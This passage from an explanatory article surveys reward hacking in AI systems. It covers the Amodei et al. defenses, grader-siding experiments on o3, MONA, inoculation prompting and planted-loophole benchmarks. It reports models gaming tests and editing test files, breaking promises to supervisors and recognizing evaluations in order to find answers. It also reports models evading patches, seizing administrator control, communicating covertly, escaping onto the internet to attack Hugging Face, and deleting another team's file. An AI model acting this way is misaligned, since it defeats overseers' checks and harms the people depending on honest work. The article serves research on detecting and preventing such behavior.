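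These two categories overlap, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. In an early version of the game, which had no boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. In response, the researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it, changing both the environment and the reward.

A bug in the environment doesn't always involve tampering either. The seekers that rode on boxes exploited the simulator, but they did find the hiders, and the scoring worked as intended. Everitt and colleagues don't count gaming a badly chosen reward as tampering, yet they describe falsifying the reward's input as a kind of gaming. The classification depends heavily on the point of view. Amodei and colleagues use the Super Mario bug to illustrate complicated systems, while Everitt and colleagues list it under tampering with the reward function. Everitt and colleagues add that a standard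 mathematical description of an environment isn't enough to determine whether an agent has tampered. Someone also has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the agent may do to it.

A designer can ask whether a hack would still raise the reward if a machine applied the written rule perfectly. Pouring bleach down the drain would, so the rule needs to change, whereas quitting before the tests run would not, so the grader needs repair. For partially observed goals, the answer depends on the rule's wording. Shutting off the camera raises the reward under "minus one for each mess in view" but not under "minus one for each mess in the office", which the robot cannot apply using its camera.

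"Proxy optimization" therefore describes Goodhart's law, feedback loops, abstract rewards and most cases of partial observation well. It covers bugs and tampering only in the weaker sense that a physical device always stands in for the rule. Amodei and colleagues accept this weaker point when they write that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective. But preventing bugs and tampering requires securing the device, which a better measure would not do.

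### Whether an agent aims at its reward

An agent can exploit a bad measure without any notion of reward, as the circuit that turned into a radio did, but deliberate tampering seems to require one. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase its observed reward. By this definition, an agent may well have an instrumental goal to tamper. But their analysis concerns agents that optimize reward, so it shows what such an agent would gain from tampering, not whether training produces one.

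Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning agents generally don't optimize for reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not involve thinking about reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The presses reinforce the computations for recognizing trash, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because its training has never reinforced decisions made to get the button pressed.

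Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. If reward always comes with reaching a certain place, training selects as strongly for agents that try to reach that place as for agents that pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

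The argument shows that high reward in training is not enough to establish a motive to tamper, but it doesn't rule the motive out. Turner has since conceded that one part of the argument is weaker for language models. They are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so early in that stage they may already produce thoughts about reward that training can reinforce.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for something close to this. Good behavior alone cannot distinguish a model that follows its developer's wishes from one that follows its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, because the two usually agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the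 preferences reversed. If G is the grader, U the users, and f and g the two styles, the measure is

rate of f when G prefers f and U prefers g − rate of f when G prefers g and U prefers f.

A positive result means the model agrees with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that styles already very common or very rare would not distort the result.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that did not include safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against European law, which served as a control. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little. That makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the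 documents. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others, including the more realistic programming exercises.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it broke the promise 9% of the time and usually gave up the task. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This resembles the choice that defines Turner's reward optimizer, but the documents also drew attention to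 honesty in general, which may have contributed.

These results are evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend more on what it believes its grader rewards. They don't show a motive to tamper, because the experiments measured coding style and honesty, and following a grader's preferences is different from altering the grader. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The second kind of model would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect it. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways.

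Redwood's two models show that tampering can appear before there is clear evidence of a motive. They edited test files because training had rewarded it, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model can learn a narrow trick like this without a general drive to seek reward. But the two models also sided more with the grader on questions of style unrelated to test files. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

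## Choosing and testing a defense

After determining whether the fault lies in the written rule or in the system that applies it, a designer can choose a remedy. Amodei and colleagues suggest ten, which they call preliminary. Five change the reward, three change what the agent knows or aims at, and two change its surroundings.

### Changing the reward

An ordinary reward function can't respond when a system games it. Amodei and colleagues propose an *adversarial reward function*, a second agent that looks for situations the first agent scores highly but a person would label as bad. For the cleaning robot, the second agent might find the policy of pouring bleach down the drain, show it to a person and lower the score. In principle this could help with any hack that a person can recognize. But the checking agent has to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks.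 The method also relies on the person's judgment, which failed when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

In *reward pretraining*, by contrast, the designer trains the reward function in advance and then freezes it so that the agent can't influence it through feedback loops or tampering. A frozen reward function can't learn from new cases, which Amodei and colleagues say may create other weaknesses. Gao and colleagues' frozen proxy reward models still failed on outputs unlike their training data. A reward function that keeps learning could correct such errors, but the agent could also influence it.

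*Counterexample resistance* is for abstract rewards that a neural network has to learn. One method is adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that fool the network, then train it on those inputs with the right labels. Amodei and colleagues note that fooling a network is just one kind of reward hacking. A reward that counts liters of bleach, for example, requires no network, so this defense would not protect it.

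*Reward capping* sets a maximum score. It helps most against rare strategies with enormous rewards, such as triggering a buffer overflow in the scoring code. In the bleach example, a cap of 2 liters means that an hour of pouring earns no more than an hour of cleaning, but two minutes of pouring earns just as much. If the robot is penalized at all for time or effort, it will still pour. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that capping can't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, and that the designer may need to cap the total rather than the reward at each step. For instance, a cap of 0.1 liter per minute would let an hour of pouring earn 6, three times as much as cleaning.

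The remaining change to the reward is to use *multiple rewards*. The designer can build separate physical implementations of one rule, such as two cameras that count messes, to guard against bugs and tampering, or use different proxies for the same goal to guard against a bad measure. Suppose the office starts with 20 messes, and the designer adds a second reward of one point for each mess that disappears from the camera's view.

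| What the robot does in an hour | Messes cleaned | Liters used | Messes gone from view | Average of the two rewards | Lower of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans throughout | 20 | 2 | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Cleans 15 messes, then pours | 15 | 16.5 | 15 | 15.75 | 15 |
| Pours throughout | 0 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Shuts off the camera, then pours | 0 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Averaging the rewards barely helps, because pouring still earns more than cleaning. Taking the lower reward makes an hour of pouring worthless, although the robot still gains by cleaning 15 messes and then pouring for the last quarter of an hour. But the robot earns the most under both rules by shutting off the camera and then pouring. Amodei and colleagues admit that some bad behavior may affect all the rewards together, as it does here.

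### Training for the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* extends the idea from a few rewards to an infinite set. Like Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, it starts from a reference policy. It considers every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under that policy, and assumes the true objective is among them. The agent is trained to maximize its return under whichever of these functions gives it the lowest return.

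The worst case has a simple form. Scale each reward so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Every reward in the set then has the form

R = rP + √(1 − r²) Z,

where P is the proxy and Z is a part of the true objective that is uncorrelated with it. The designer knows nothing else about Z, so the worst Z is the one that most heavily penalizes whatever the new policy does differently. The worst-case return is

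r E[P] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E[P]²).

E[P] is the new policy's average proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the reference policy's, and subtracting E[P]² leaves the part of that difference that the proxy doesn't account for. The penalty has about half the weight of the proxy reward at r = 0.9 and more than three times its weight at r = 0.3.

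If the reference policy never pours bleach down the drain, the penalty for doing so can be unlimited, but so can the penalty for a better way of cleaning that the reference policy never tries.

The paper tested this method in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and glucose monitoring, in Tomato Watering, and on a language model trained with a small reward model. It mainly compared the method with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which also penalizes distance from the reference policy but optimizes a single proxy. The new method had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on true reward. On the language model, the paper also tried an ensemble of reward models, which is close to the 2016 proposal. The ensemble improved the true return only slightly over the reference policy, and its worst-case return was lower than the new method's.

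These results are encouraging, but the new method trains directly for worst-case return, so a good result on that measure is weaker evidence than a large gain in true reward would be. The older method also improved when the researchers trained it to estimate more accurately how far the policy had moved. Nobody has a principled way to choose r. The researchers tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case return.

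### Changing what the agent knows or aims at

*Model lookahead* defends against tampering by rewarding an agent for the states it expects to reach instead of the state it is in. It applies to agents that plan with a model of the future. The designer can penalize such an agent for planning to replace its reward function, before the replacement puts the reward out of the designer's control. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug but doesn't want to become an addict.

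In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, an agent could change its reward function so that rocks count in its favor. With lookahead, the agent would judge a plan to do this by the reward function it has before the change. Under that function, collecting one diamond and two rocks would be worth −1 and collecting only the diamond would be worth 1, so the agent would have no reason to make the change. Amodei and colleagues suggest lookahead only for "some setups", and it can't repair a bad reward function. For example, a robot rewarded for using bleach would still plan to pour it down the drain.

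Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a related approach in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives early steps credit for later rewards, so it can reinforce a two-step hack, such as covering the camera and then ignoring the messes. MONA credits each step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of whether the step is a good idea. Covering the camera brings no immediate reward and an overseer has no reason to approve of it, so training doesn't reinforce it, even if the overseer never works out its purpose.

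In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA avoided this. However, an agent trained with MONA may miss good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step.

With *adversarial blinding*, the designer tries to keep the agent from understanding how its reward is generated. A second network is trained to predict this from the agent's internal state, and the agent is penalized when the network succeeds. Amodei and colleagues name no specific drawback, and they claim only that blinding would make the reward difficult to hack. It would do little against hacks that need no understanding, as in the case of the circuit that became a radio. It also seems hard to apply to language models, which are trained on a great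 deal of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

*Variable indifference* would let an agent optimize some variables without trying to influence others, such as its own reward function or the people who judge it. Naming the right variables is difficult. A robot indifferent to whether its camera is on could still hang a cloth over the lens. Amodei and colleagues warn that the designer may pick a partly observed version of a variable instead of the variable itself, which brings back partial observation, one of the original sources of reward hacking.

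### Securing the surroundings

*Careful engineering* addresses bugs in complicated systems. Amodei and colleagues recommend testing, formal verification (mathematical proof that code meets its specification) and sandboxes that isolate the agent from its reward signal. They don't expect these to catch every bug, but hope that a small, highly reliable "core" agent could restrain the rest of the system.

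Making tests harder to exploit is among the better supported of the ten defenses. According to Rogero, sources generally agree that it reduces hacking. Jose and Stastny patched the flaws in their programming environment and trained models on the patched version as a comparison group. Those models didn't learn to hack.

Patching works less well when an agent keeps looking for ways around the patch. Rogero describes how Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub commands, and its agents then tried other commands to get around the block. At OpenAI, models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. The company noticed only when the system crashed in July 2026. It revoked the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same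 system. Soon afterward, they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

The last of the ten proposals is the *trip wire*, a loophole that the designer plants and monitors. The agent can exploit it but wouldn't if it had the right values. If the agent does exploit it, the system alerts the designer and stops the agent. Amodei and colleagues say that trip wires don't solve reward hacking but may reduce the risk or help to diagnose it.

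### Permission to hack

A more recent remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is meant to limit the damage from hacking rather than prevent it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), found that models that learned to hack programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The researchers then added a line to the training prompt stating that hacking was acceptable. The models still hacked more than 99% of the time, but the broader misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

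One explanation is that a model given permission to hack is following instructions when it does, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. Rogero cautions that the technique has known gaps and that researchers poorly understand why it works. The technique also leaves the original problem in place, since a program that passes its tests by quitting early is still useless. Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit, with misbehavior scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack, but they cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) that found no measurable benefit in the models tested.

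Inoculation prompting requires control over the training prompts, so Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could first teach a model that reward hacking is allowed, in case someone else trained it later. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model appeared to accept this view, since it described hacking favorably, defended the view in debate and approved of its own hacks.

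The remedy did not have the intended effect. After learning to hack, the four models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehavior, where higher is worse, while five hacking models without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, those four would be the worst of the nine only once in 126 times. The models trained on the documents also learned to hack faster. In a separate experiment, documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views led hacking models to adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between hacking and bad behavior. Asking a model what it thinks of hacking was therefore a poor test of whether the remedy had worked.

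### Delusion boxes

Amodei and colleagues proposed testing defenses with more realistic versions of the *delusion box*, a device from earlier theoretical work that sits between an agent and its environment and lets the agent alter what it perceives. An agent that optimizes for its observed reward can use the box to make itself perceive perfect success without changing the world outside. The experimenter can see both sides, and so can tell whether a defense works by comparing what the agent perceives with what it has achieved.

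Researchers can attach a delusion box, which lets an agent distort its own perceptions, to any reinforcement learning environment. Amodei and colleagues thought it would be more valuable to build environments where the opportunity for such distortion arises naturally. In a detailed physics simulation, for example, an agent might bend the light around itself to change what it sees. Their aim was to develop learning methods that pursue external goals across many such environments. The bucket in Tomato Watering, which makes every tomato look watered, is a simple delusion box.

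### Planted loopholes

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built something similar to the 2016 paper's trip wires, but used it to measure hacking rather than stop it. They had language models play text-based games with access to a simulated file system that contained planted loopholes. In single-player games, a model could open a hidden file with the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. A program recorded each use of a loophole, so no person or other model had to judge whether hacking had occurred.

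Researchers tested 12 models on 21 games, having each model play each game three times in a row and repeating that series five times. On average, the models hacked in 17.2% of series. Rates for individual models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the type of loophole mattered at least as much. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, yet it exploited the code bug in 28% of series. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series and tampered with what the opponent saw in 5.7%. A designer who planted only one kind of trip wire could easily misjudge a model.

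In a smaller set of experiments with five models, Roth and colleagues made three of the puzzles harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models hacked more as the difficulty increased. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. Rogero draws a similar lesson from the results, that a model that doesn't hack standard tasks may hack harder versions.

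All five models hacked less when Roth and colleagues told them to follow the rules, and less again when the prompt explicitly forbade hacking, but some hacking remained. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under this pressure. Instructions were less effective in earlier results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the 2025 figures that Rogero reproduces, the rate of hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extends the planted loopholes to realistic coding tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, to test whether a warning also prevents exploits it doesn't cover.

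Roth and colleagues also looked at what happens after a first hack, and they call hacking "addictive". Three models played series of ten Wordle games with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

This fits the 2016 prediction that an agent won't stop once it has found a hack, but the cause may be different. The models received no training between games, so nothing had reinforced the hack. They may have just remembered where the file was. The runs with a first hack may also have been the most prone to hacking from the start, in which case the first hack needn't have caused the later ones. The result comes from one game and 20 runs per model, and two other models never hacked in this setup.

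Automatic detection also has limits. The program counts any reading of the hidden file as a hack, even if a model opened it out of curiosity, and it can't detect a loophole that nobody planted. Amodei and colleagues raised a more serious concern in 2016, that a capable agent might "see through" a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 already recognizes some tests. It sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers, succeeding in two runs and failing in sixteen. Another model could use the same knowledge to behave well until the test was over.

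### Reading a low score

Gray Swan's tracker of safety tests appears to show less cheating in newer models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while the Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Gray Swan publishes a score for each model but does not claim a trend.

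The scores show that high rates of cheating aren't inevitable in capable models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers are less likely to have trained on the answers. But the estimates are rough. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each score is also an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

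A fall in the average also has several possible causes. Developers may have trained the tendency out, or newer models may be better at recognizing tests. If models cheat more when a task is hard for them, as the results on difficulty suggest, a more capable model will also cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because it can do more of them honestly. The old rate could return on harder tasks.

The tracker also defines cheating broadly. In one example from Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent freed up the space, so by the 2016 definitions this looks more like a negative side effect than reward hacking. A model's score could therefore fall because it takes more care with other people's files, even if it exploits its reward just as often.
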